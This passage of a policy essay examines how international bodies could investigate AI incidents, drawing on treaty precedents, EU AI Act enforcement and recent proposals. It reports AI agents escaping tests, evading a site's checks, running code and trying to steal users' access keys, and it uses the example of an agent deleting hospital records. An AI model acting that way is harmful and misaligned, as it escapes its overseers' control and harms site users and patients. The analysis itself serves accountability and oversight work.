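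Even so, the calculation shows that one acceptance can matter more than a hundred others. If the United States joined the 150, the body could cover up to 85% of computing power, rather than 10%, while the share of states accepting would rise by only half a percentage point.

### States that stay out and states that leave

As with the Fact-Finding Commission, some of the states most likely to be investigated have stayed out of the Watercourses Convention. Only China, Turkey and Burundi voted against the treaty when the General Assembly adopted it in 1997, and major rivers flow from all three into other countries. China objected to the rules on settling disputes, among other things. Iraq and Syria, which depend on water from Turkey, later joined, as did Vietnam, which is downstream of China on the Mekong. Vietnam therefore cannot use the treaty's investigation procedure against China, the neighbour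 most likely to affect its water.

An AI treaty could divide its members in the same way. States that import AI systems are downstream and would gain from a right to investigate, while the few that host the developers would have to open their companies' records.

A voluntary body's record is also hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join. If every member of an AI commission cooperated with its first ten inquiries, the commission might have found a good way of working, or it might have attracted only governments that would have cooperated anyway. In either case, we would learn little about how a reluctant government would behave.

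States can also withdraw after accepting. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) calls withdrawal clauses "pervasive". The best-known exit from the optional clause is the United States'. It had accepted the clause in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. By early 1984 it was supporting rebels against Nicaragua's government and had taken part in mining the country's harbours. On April 6, expecting a lawsuit, it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately, and Nicaragua sued three days later.

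That November the Court ruled that the promise of six months' notice still applied and that it could hear the case. In January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in the proceedings, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether. The exit took effect in April 1986 but did not stop the case, and in June the Court held that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

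This case supports both sides of the argument about voluntary acceptance. Because a superpower had accepted the Court's jurisdiction 38 years earlier, the Court could establish facts about that state's covert war even after the state withdrew from the proceedings. But the Court lost the state's general acceptance and has not regained it four decades later.

The notice period decided the outcome, and many states have since made sure they are not bound by one. As Penny explains, a state may reserve the right to change or end its declaration at once. Canada used this right in May 1994 to exclude disputes over its fishing enforcement in part of the north-west Atlantic. Two days later, a law authorising enforcement beyond Canada's fishing zone took effect. In March 1995 Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, and the Court found that it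 had no jurisdiction because of the new reservation.

Canada went further in August 2023, two months after Iran sued it. A state must now give Canada six months' written notice before bringing a case under the optional clause, and Canada can change its declaration at any time during those six months, so it could read the complaint, decide that it might lose, and exclude the dispute. Britain and Latvia had already introduced similar notice rules. Penny argues that Canada might as well revoke such a declaration if it is unwilling to make a meaningful commitment. The criticism is fair, although a case can still proceed under the declaration if Canada chooses not to exclude it.

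An AI treaty could guard against such exits more easily than the optional clause does. Serious incidents usually come without warning, so a government would rarely know it needed to leave until after the harm had occurred. A rule that withdrawal takes a year and never affects earlier incidents would deal with most of the remaining cases. The International Criminal Court has a comparable rule. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, but in March 2025 Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant, for killings allegedly committed while the country was still a member.

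A treaty clause cannot force a government to cooperate if that government is willing to break the treaty. Under the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, Pakistan can take certain objections to Indian dams to a neutral expert without India's agreement. It did so over the Baglihar dam in 2005, and both governments accepted the expert's binding decision two years later, according to the guide to the UN Watercourses Convention. In April 2025, after an attack in Kashmir that India blamed on Pakistan, India declared the treaty suspended and stopped cooperating with an expert considering two other dams.

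### Does voluntary acceptance make a body useless?

Critics of voluntary bodies can argue that states expecting accusations will stay out or leave in time to avoid investigation, and that a body cannot establish anything important without their cooperation. On this view, it will investigate only states with little to hide, and those inquiries are not worth the cost of a standing institution.

The claim that likely suspects stay out is often true, but it depends on governments knowing long in advance who the suspects will be. Judging by Vermeer and Akande's figures, they often do not. In 111 of the 150 contentious cases brought to the International Court of Justice by December 2019, one state started the case alone, relying on consent the other had given earlier. Both sides agreed to submit the dispute in only 18. Many of the governments that faced those 111 cases would presumably have refused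 consent if asked when the case was brought. Advance consent works partly because governments give it when both the benefits and the dangers seem remote.

For AI, some states face more of this uncertainty than others. France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have their own developers and also depend on foreign systems, so they could plausibly either request an inquiry or have their own companies investigated. The United States and China can be fairly sure that most requests would concern their companies, although each might want answers from the other after an incident at home.

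The same figures suggest a way to get more advance consent. States relied on the optional clause in 53 of the 111 cases, but two-thirds of all claims to jurisdiction rested on treaties, most of them on a particular subject. Governments seem more willing to accept outside scrutiny when it is part of a treaty they want for other reasons than when they have to accept it separately. A stand-alone declaration accepting AI investigations would probably attract fewer states than a similar clause in an agreement on, say, access to advanced chips.

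An investigation can still succeed when the suspected state refuses to help. Working from outside the country, the teams investigating Syria identified the perpetrators of several attacks. A refusal can also be evidence, though it is weaker evidence if innocent governments often refuse too. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a developer ignored a serious warning before an incident. If host states would refuse access in 90% of cases where the developer had done so and in 30% of cases where it had not, a refusal should raise the investigators' estimate to 75%. If governments protect trade secrets so routinely that 80% would refuse even when the developer had done nothing wrong, the estimate should rise only to 53%.

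These percentages are invented, but they show why advance consent remains valuable even when a state later breaks its promise. A state that never accepted inquiries can say it refuses them all on principle, so others learn very little from its refusal. A state that accepted them ten years ago, admitted investigators twice and then shut them out has more to explain. Even then, nobody can tell from the refusal which safeguard failed, so it would not help other hospitals avoid the same accident.

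Important cases would remain even if states could refuse an investigation, because willing states also have accidents, and most governments want to know why an agent deleted a hospital's records. For them the main benefit of a standing body is speed. A state using the Watercourses procedure may wait nine months for a commission with a chair, far longer than some AI logs last. On the day it learned of an incident, a standing team could ask the developer to preserve its records, and it could begin with the victim's systems while diplomats discussed the rest of the investigation. A standing team saves no time if the host state never agrees, as in Kunduz, but a small roster of experts costs little to maintain between cases.

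Stricter terms may not suit every voluntary body, because some states may then decline to join. The Watercourses Convention, which provides for compulsory fact-finding, took 17 years to enter into force and still has only 43 parties. The United States, China, India and Russia are not among them. Compulsory fact-finding cannot be the only reason, since upstream states also disliked the treaty's rules on sharing water. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties despite far more intrusive inspections, but it restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it, which gave governments with chemical industries a practical reason to join.

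The choice between strict and lenient terms therefore depends on what each important host state would do under them. Suppose a major host state would join a lenient treaty and admit investigators after three incidents in ten, but would stay out of a strict one and cooperate voluntarily after only one in ten. The lenient treaty, though weak, would then produce more investigations. If the same state would join the strict treaty in exchange for something it wanted, and honour it eight times in ten, the strict treaty would produce far more. Negotiators will not know these numbers, but they could write a single treaty that requires every member to preserve evidence and lets members opt out of on-site access. A reluctant host state could then join without promising to admit anyone, and the logs would still exist if it later decided to let investigators in.

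## Can the facts be established without the state's consent?

Investigators can often establish what an AI agent did without the host state's consent, because the victim holds part of the evidence. To find out why the agent did it, they usually need the developer's records. The European Union can demand some of these records as a condition of selling in its market, the developer can offer them, and a court in the host state can order the developer to hand them over. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could disrupt a company's cooperation with foreigners even when the company is willing.

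### Inquiries that never entered the country

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council created a commission of inquiry on North Korea, chaired by the retired Australian judge Michael Kirby. North Korea refused to let the commissioners in, and China did not invite them to its side of the border, so they held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 people testified. The commission interviewed about 240 others in private, many of whom feared for relatives still in North Korea.

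The commissioners compared the accounts of former prisoners and guards with each other and with satellite photographs of the prison camps. The photographs could confirm the camps' locations and layout, but only witnesses could describe what happened inside. In February 2014 the commission estimated that North Korea held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, and concluded that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which required reliable information, consistent with other material, that would lead a sensible person to believe the event had happened. The OPCW's team in Syria later used the same standard.

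Relying on witnesses has risks. In January 2015 Shin Dong-hyuk, the best known of them, admitted that he had changed the places and dates of some events in his account. North Korea used this to dismiss the whole report, but the main findings survived because many other witnesses had described the same practices. An AI inquiry that depended on one former engineer would have no other testimony to support its findings if that engineer's account were discredited.

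The UN's evidence mechanism for Syria, which the General Assembly created in December 2016 by 105 votes to 15, works towards a higher standard of proof. Its staff gather material from witnesses, charities, governments and other UN bodies, check where each item came from, and prepare files for national prosecutors, who must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The mechanism's head first visited Damascus in December 2024, after Assad had fled.

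By then other people had carried a great deal of evidence out of Syria. A military police photographer known as Caesar had smuggled out tens of thousands of photographs, many showing people who had died in detention. A private group of investigators had removed hundreds of thousands of pages of government documents. German prosecutors used material from both sources in Koblenz, where a court sentenced the former intelligence officer Anwar Raslan to life imprisonment in 2022.

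Both UN bodies examined abuses that officials had repeated thousands of times, so the investigators could establish a pattern even if they were wrong about one case. An AI incident may be a single event that lasts three days, which makes each missing record more serious.

### AI evidence outside the developer

The attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers share software packages, shows how much outsiders can find out. The site suspended new registrations for four days from May 12, 2026, and the organisation that runs it removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. Independent researchers who examined the uploaded packages concluded that a language model had written them. The AI agents behind the attack had also identified themselves as OpenAI's. Infostart's *Újabb kibertámadásról derült ki, hogy az OpenAI megvadult robotja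 áll mögötte* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, adds that the methods closely resembled those used in an attack on a German site, DseWiki, around the same time. In September OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

The researchers could also challenge the company's description of events. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, carry out harmless tasks and collect public information. The researchers found that the agents had evaded the site's email checks, run their own code on one of its systems and tried to steal users' access keys. It is still unclear whether the agents obtained any keys, and the packages do not show why they tried.

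Before OpenAI confirmed its involvement, the evidence might have met the North Korea commission's standard, but it probably would not have satisfied a criminal court, because anyone can put the company's name on a malicious package.

| Evidence outside the developer | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's logs and damaged files | What the agent did, when, and with whose credentials | The agent may have altered or deleted them |
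| Records of cloud and internet companies | Which customer was using a server or internet address | Companies may delete them early, and many are in a host state |
| Files the agent left on public sites | Its methods, and clues to its origin | Others can imitate them |
| Tests of a publicly available model | Whether the model tends to behave in this way | The model in the incident may have been a different version |
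| Contractors' records | How a test was set up and what went wrong | Contracts may forbid disclosure |
| Former employees | Warnings and decisions inside the company | Each saw only part of what happened, and disclosure may be illegal |

Contractors' records can be useful. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude reached the real internet during Anthropic's tests because of a configuration error at its testing partner, Irregular. Irregular is a security company founded in Israel, so some evidence about an American developer's incident may be outside the United States.

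Network records often lead back to a host state. A victim's logs usually show the internet address an attack came from. If the address belongs to a cloud company, only that company can say which customer was using it. The largest cloud companies are mostly American or Chinese.

A host state cannot easily stop a foreign victim from giving investigators access to its own servers, but it can forbid domestic cloud companies to answer investigators and make witnesses afraid to talk. Even a fairly protective whistleblower law may not help a witness who speaks to an international body. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report serious dangers within the company or to state or federal authorities. An engineer who gave documents about such a danger to a UN investigator could be sued over trade secrets.

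### What the EU can demand from companies that sell there

The EU can set conditions for selling AI in Europe without American or Chinese permission. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

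These duties have applied since August 2025. Legislators have in effect postponed a separate duty, in Article 73, to report incidents that involve high-risk systems. The European Commission had announced that this duty would start in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems and will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems apply. Legislators have delayed those rules until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. If an agent deleted a European hospital's records today, the developer of the underlying model might have to report it, but the firm that built the agent might not.

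The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It normally starts with a request for information under Article 91, which must state its legal basis and purpose, the material required, a deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Office can do this through the interface that customers use or, where necessary, with access to the source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher amount is the limit.

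In late August the AI Office sent its first requests, asking developers of advanced models how they protected those models, used outside evaluators and monitored the models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

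On November 6 the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Brussels had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, even if it can be fined for hiding one.

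The Commission received the companies' replies on November 24, more than four months after the Hugging Face breach. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still being tested?

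The companies may argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as a central question in the case. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* concludes that internal research models and pre-market tests are generally outside the Act's scope. In Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, similarly describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

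The Commission has given slightly different answers. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market. The official's version fits the exemption better, but regulators would have to wait for harm before they could act.

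Even on that reading, the Commission's authority in the Hugging Face case is clearer over the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol than over the unreleased research model behind most of the attacking agents. The unreleased model is probably more important for explaining the attack. The breach also happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the companies may dispute whether it can fine them for events in July.

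### A company with no office in Europe

A company based outside the EU that sells an advanced model in the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps documents for regulators and answers their questions. The Commission can then send its requests to an address in the EU, but the original logs and the engineers may still be abroad. The rules on general-purpose models also do not let officials search the developer's offices, even inside the EU.

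The Commission's main threat is to bar a developer from the European market. This should matter a great deal to OpenAI or Anthropic, but much less to a developer with few European customers. Such a developer could leave, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine because courts do not ordinarily enforce a foreign government's regulatory penalties. If the developer had released its model for anyone to download, banning further distribution would not remove the copies already in use.

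Officials also need enough staff to use these powers. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the whole AI Office has about 125 staff and must also deal with copyright, codes of practice and dozens of companies.

With enough staff, the Commission could obtain internal documents that OpenAI did not have to give METR, and could punish false answers. But its questions must concern compliance with the Act, and it has to protect trade secrets. A Commission spokesman has said that companies have already provided information, but he declined to describe it. The Commission might decide, on good evidence, that a company managed risk badly, yet not explain publicly why the company's agents behaved as they did.

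A smaller affected state cannot copy this approach. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). If Kenya passed a similar law, an American developer could more easily ignore it. Kenya would also have no general right to see the Commission's file.

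The host state can also interfere with an investigation. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality. The company restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1. The New Indian Express reports that it took the EU months to test Mythos after the American orders, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur. The Commerce Department's order could have stopped an accident investigation, though that was not its purpose.

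Political pressure might achieve the same result without an export order. President Trump regularly accuses the EU of using technology laws to target American companies, so a formal investigation could become part of a trade dispute. European governments might give up the accident report to avoid new tariffs.

### When the company agrees

A developer can invite outside reviewers without asking its government, as OpenAI did when it gave METR and Redwood Research some of its records. Such reviewers can examine evidence that no foreign regulator has seen, including transcripts and accounts from the developer's staff. They can therefore find the cause of an incident if the company lets them ask the right questions.

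This access is easy to withdraw. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for such testing, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. Voluntary agreements have worked better in the United States. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although Perez reports that it did so under protest. Beyond these agreements, American officials had more powers than British officials to use against a company that refused.

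In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators could be present when an incident happened and preserve records before routine deletion. They would already know the engineers and systems, which invited reviewers had to learn about in a few days. But over time they might become too friendly with the people they were checking, and, like METR, they would depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

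The terms of an agreement can reduce this problem. A foundation or a group of governments could pay the evaluators, and the company could give up the right to dismiss them during an investigation and let them request any relevant record instead of choosing the records itself. Perez goes further and argues that supervisors and independent evaluators should have access they can enforce.

Some secrecy is reasonable even under such an agreement. A public report should not contain patients' names, the weights of a model or instructions for breaking into a hospital. But a company has an interest in classing embarrassing facts as secrets, so someone other than the company should settle disputes about redactions. If the company withheld evidence, the investigators should also be free to say so and to explain how this affected their conclusions.

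A customer can negotiate for access to evidence before anything goes wrong. A hospital's contract could require the developer to keep logs for a year, preserve the exact model version after an incident and give both to an independent investigator. The contract could also set a large payment for breaking these terms and send disputes to arbitration. The United States and China both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. A government that buys AI for hundreds of hospitals would have more bargaining power than any one of them.

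An award of money does not supply the missing logs. A contract also protects only customers, so it would not have helped Hugging Face or RubyGems.

A company's consent may also be useless if its government objects. The Commerce Department's June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so foreign evaluators working inside the company would have lost access too. For a Chinese developer, the obstacle would be the Chinese government's control over data leaving the country. Voluntary access works best when the host state has no strong opinion about the incident, which is least likely after a catastrophe.

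### Help from the host state's police and courts

Police can obtain foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to use its domestic powers. If patients died in Kenya, Kenyan prosecutors could open a case and send a request to the US Department of Justice. American prosecutors could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its logs, then send copies to Nairobi. This would give investigators some of the best evidence, including sworn testimony and records the developer did not want to release.

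Requests for evidence held in another country are usually slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Many AI logs would be gone by then. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with about 80 parties, partly solves this problem. A party can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting party prepares the full request. Police can send urgent requests through a 24-hour network of contacts.

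The Budapest Convention also lets police in one state party obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. A cooperative developer could therefore send its logs directly to investigators. If the developer refuses, investigators again need the host state's help.

That state can refuse assistance if it believes the request threatens its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The United States is a party to the Budapest Convention, but China is not. In October 2025 China signed a newer UN convention on cybercrime, while the United States did not sign at the opening ceremony. The two countries have a separate assistance agreement, but a hospital in Kenya cannot use it. A 2018 Chinese law forbids people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal authorities without official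 approval.

This system works poorly for accidents, even when the host state is willing to help. Many requests can succeed only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and the Budapest Convention defines illegal access as intentional. If nobody at the developer meant the agent to break into a network, there may be no hacking offence. Prosecutors have a better basis for a request when someone has died, because most legal systems punish some forms of negligent killing. But the requesting state may have to promise to use the evidence only in its criminal case, which would keep it out of a public accident report.

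Another possibility is Section 1782, a US law that lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. Foreign litigants can apply to the court without asking the executive branch. The United States has in effect consented in advance, though the judge can still decline.

An international AI investigation would probably not qualify under Section 1782. In 2022 the US Supreme Court limited the provision to governmental or intergovernmental bodies that adjudicate disputes, which would exclude a commission that established causes without giving judgment. The families of the dead patients might still be able to use it for a lawsuit in Kenya. The no-blame rule could therefore make a commission more acceptable to governments but prevent it from using Section 1782 to obtain American evidence.

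### Would enforcing existing law be quicker?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks governments should use existing laws before negotiating new ones. Responding to a Finnish and Norwegian call for UN members to consider a global AI institution, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that politicians were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, according to cash.ch. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the companies carried on. In his view, the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions to end the companies' irresponsible behaviour quickly.

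A regulator can question developers sooner than governments can bring an inspection treaty into force. The EU sent developers binding questions within a month of gaining its powers, without needing another government's approval. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after governments began signing it. States negotiated the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents within months, but it gave nobody a right to inspect.

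The punishments Spielkamp has in mind are harder to impose. The AI Act provides for fines on companies that supply general-purpose models, but not for prison sentences for their managers. A fine of 3% of annual turnover reaches a billion euros only if turnover exceeds about €33 billion. American hacking law provides for prison sentences, but mainly for intentional break-ins. A prosecutor might argue that a company that restarts a test after its agents have escaped has accepted the risk of another break-in, but that would be hard to argue under a law written for human hackers.

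Prosecution could also make the causes harder to establish, because engineers would lose the protection of a no-blame inquiry. This may be justified if executives knowingly endangered people, but after a genuine accident it could leave other developers without the information they need to prevent another.

Enforcement and negotiation can proceed together. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has promised to continue both despite American opposition. But money and staff are limited, and a European official who spends a year drafting a treaty cannot spend that time examining OpenAI's replies. The evaluation unit has 36 people, so Spielkamp has a good case for hiring investigators first.

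His argument is weakest for countries that have neither the EU's market nor America's authority over the companies. Kenya signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, while the United States and China did not. Stricter EU enforcement might make a developer more careful everywhere, which would benefit Kenyan hospitals. If an AI agent still deleted their records, Kenya would depend on Europeans to investigate and share their findings.

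## What has been proposed for AI, and what access would each proposal give?

None of the main proposals from governments or the UN would let investigators into an AI developer's offices after an accident. Most would have countries exchange incident reports, which is useful but would not test the developer's account. A draft treaty on superintelligence, published by American researchers in 2025, would give inspectors a right of entry within 24 hours. However, they would look for forbidden AI development, and either the United States or China could block a visit.

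To judge what access a proposal would give, we need to know what event triggers an inquiry, who may open one, what investigators may see, whether a state may refuse, and who publishes the findings. Few of the proposals specify more than two of these.

### The Finnish–Norwegian Call

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for tighter control of the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and lists the 22 leaders who had signed at the launch. They came from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United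 States, China, Britain and France were not on the list (Hindustan Times, 2026), but other leaders can still sign.

The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give qualified independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

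The trigger for this institution would be a model crossing a threshold, not an accident. States might meet because a company had trained a model that could help design a virus, even if nobody had been hurt. But if an agent built on a model below the threshold deleted a hospital's records and patients died, the institution would have no obvious role. The signatories ask for access for evaluators who examine a model before its release. A later agreement could extend that access to accident investigators, since "verification" is a broad word, but the Call itself is not binding and creates no agency.

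Governments could start sharing incident reports much sooner. Suppose a developer tells its own government that the hospital gave the agent too many permissions, and that government forwards the report to the country where the patients died. The hospital then knows the developer's explanation but still cannot check it against the logs.

### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown proposal

In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 people, some by video link. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, and executives from seven AI companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call on AI security. Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX. That count doesn't show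 whether the United States signed, because the Treasury secretary is neither a head of state nor a head of government.

ABC Color reports that the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notification of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and policymakers agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

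The Paris Call is more useful to an investigator than the Finnish–Norwegian one because its signatories include the companies, which hold the logs. But letting experts evaluate a model is different from giving them the records of what one agent did on one night in July. The signatories also agreed to study a special mechanism for international cooperation, which could be an investigating body or only a list of contacts.

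Macron argued in a video message that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition of market access, though so far this is only an argument. If the signatories added a duty to cooperate with investigators to that condition, they would have some leverage over a developer even when its government was unhelpful.

Macron sent that message to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN co-hosted on November 23. There Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wanted credible, independent oversight to support it, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). He also wanted countries to use common terms, make their risk assessments comparable and share lessons from serious incidents, without all adopting the same model of regulation.

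Independent oversight could include investigating accidents, but Guterres did not propose an investigator. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate. The UN-supported network for building AI skills, which now has 27 centres in five regions, might help affected states sooner. If the centres trained people to copy servers and preserve logs, a hospital in a poorer country could secure its own evidence while diplomats were still negotiating.

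### When should an incident trigger an international response?

Governments that want to share information about AI incidents or investigate them need a rule for deciding which are serious. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI law and from the rules for health emergencies, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, kept eight, and arranged them in a flowchart. The flowchart leads to "escalate" if an incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

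The assessor begins by asking whether AI was a cause and whether the system is in scope. Three kinds of event then escalate at once, even if nobody has yet been hurt:

- an AI system helps somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- somebody steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned;
- the developer loses control of the system.

The precedent was the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met the third condition for escalation as soon as OpenAI understood what its agents were doing.

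For other events, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and, if so, counts them all as a single incident. An incident escalates if its harm reaches Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic"). Less severe incidents can escalate if several countries must act to stop their spread, or if permanent damage in one country has effects in others. A near miss produces only an alert.

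The criteria are unclear about when an incident warrants an international response. In the flowchart, Level 4 harm is enough by itself, but elsewhere Gomez and colleagues write that such harm escalates when it also spreads across borders. If assessors scored the two deaths in the hospital case at Level 4 and only one hospital used the agent, the incident would warrant an international response under the flowchart but might not under the other version. An investigating body would have to settle this before adopting the criteria, because states would argue about it in the first difficult case.

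### Measuring what cannot be undone

The test for permanent damage is the most original part of the framework. Gomez and colleagues assess recovery in four layers:

1. Can anyone stop the process that is causing harm?
2. Can the responsible company regain control of the system?
3. Can it restore the earlier technical state, such as the model and its data?
4. Can society recover what it has lost, such as trust in an institution?

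At each layer, D is the share of the earlier state that is lost for good, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the company can never regain control, D is 1 at the third and fourth layers too, because restoring a system requires being able to direct it.

Nobody knows D on the first day, so the decision to escalate is based on the worst value consistent with the first reports, which the framework calls D-ceiling. In the hospital case, the staff can switch the agent off, so D is close to 0 at the first two layers. At the third layer, D-ceiling is close to 1 because both the medication records and the backups appear to be gone. If a technician finds an old copy a week later, assessors can lower the estimate.

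Gomez and colleagues take the reasoning from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain, keeping the ability to act later has a value of its own. The reasoning also applies to evidence, since a government that first treats an incident as minor may find the logs gone if it later decides the incident was serious.

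### How the study tested its thresholds

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented cases. For each case, they asked which criterion would have triggered escalation and what evidence available at the time would have supported it. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see which changes would alter the result. Five cases were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded.

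Under the framework, a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries qualified for immediate escalation. An exposed database at the AI-agent platform Moltbook qualified for an alert. Researchers had reached it in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, but little harm had followed. An alleged ricin plot in India was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets was also discarded, because the framework adds no exclusions of its own but follows those in existing laws, which often exclude military systems.

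The results are less clear for harms that accumulate. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so the case escalated only when the assessors considered the images together. Yet Gomez and colleagues report that the case never reached Level 4 in any one category of harm, and they found the same problem with psychological harm from chatbots. The assessors seem to have used judgement where the thresholds fell short. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and ten cases are too few to show how often the thresholds would fail.

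Some harms have no starting point. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because such harm is constant and occurs in many countries, a rule based on cross-border harm would always be triggered, which would make it useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise above an agreed baseline, as banks do with fraud losses. Such a rise could then trigger an inquiry, although in most cases only the developer would have the data to calculate it.

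This dependence on developers affects sudden incidents too. A company may notice that somebody has stolen its model but not see what the thief does with it, while the victim of an attack using the model may not know where the attack came from. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting for this reason. They also left intent out of the criteria, because assessors rarely know it at the start. Leaving it out would suit a no-blame investigator, who could begin work before anyone had decided whether the event was an accident or an attack.

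The framework is better than any government text at defining what should trigger an international response. It does not specify which body would respond or what that body's members could see, so a state could accept every threshold and still keep investigators out.

### Proposals for sharing what is already known

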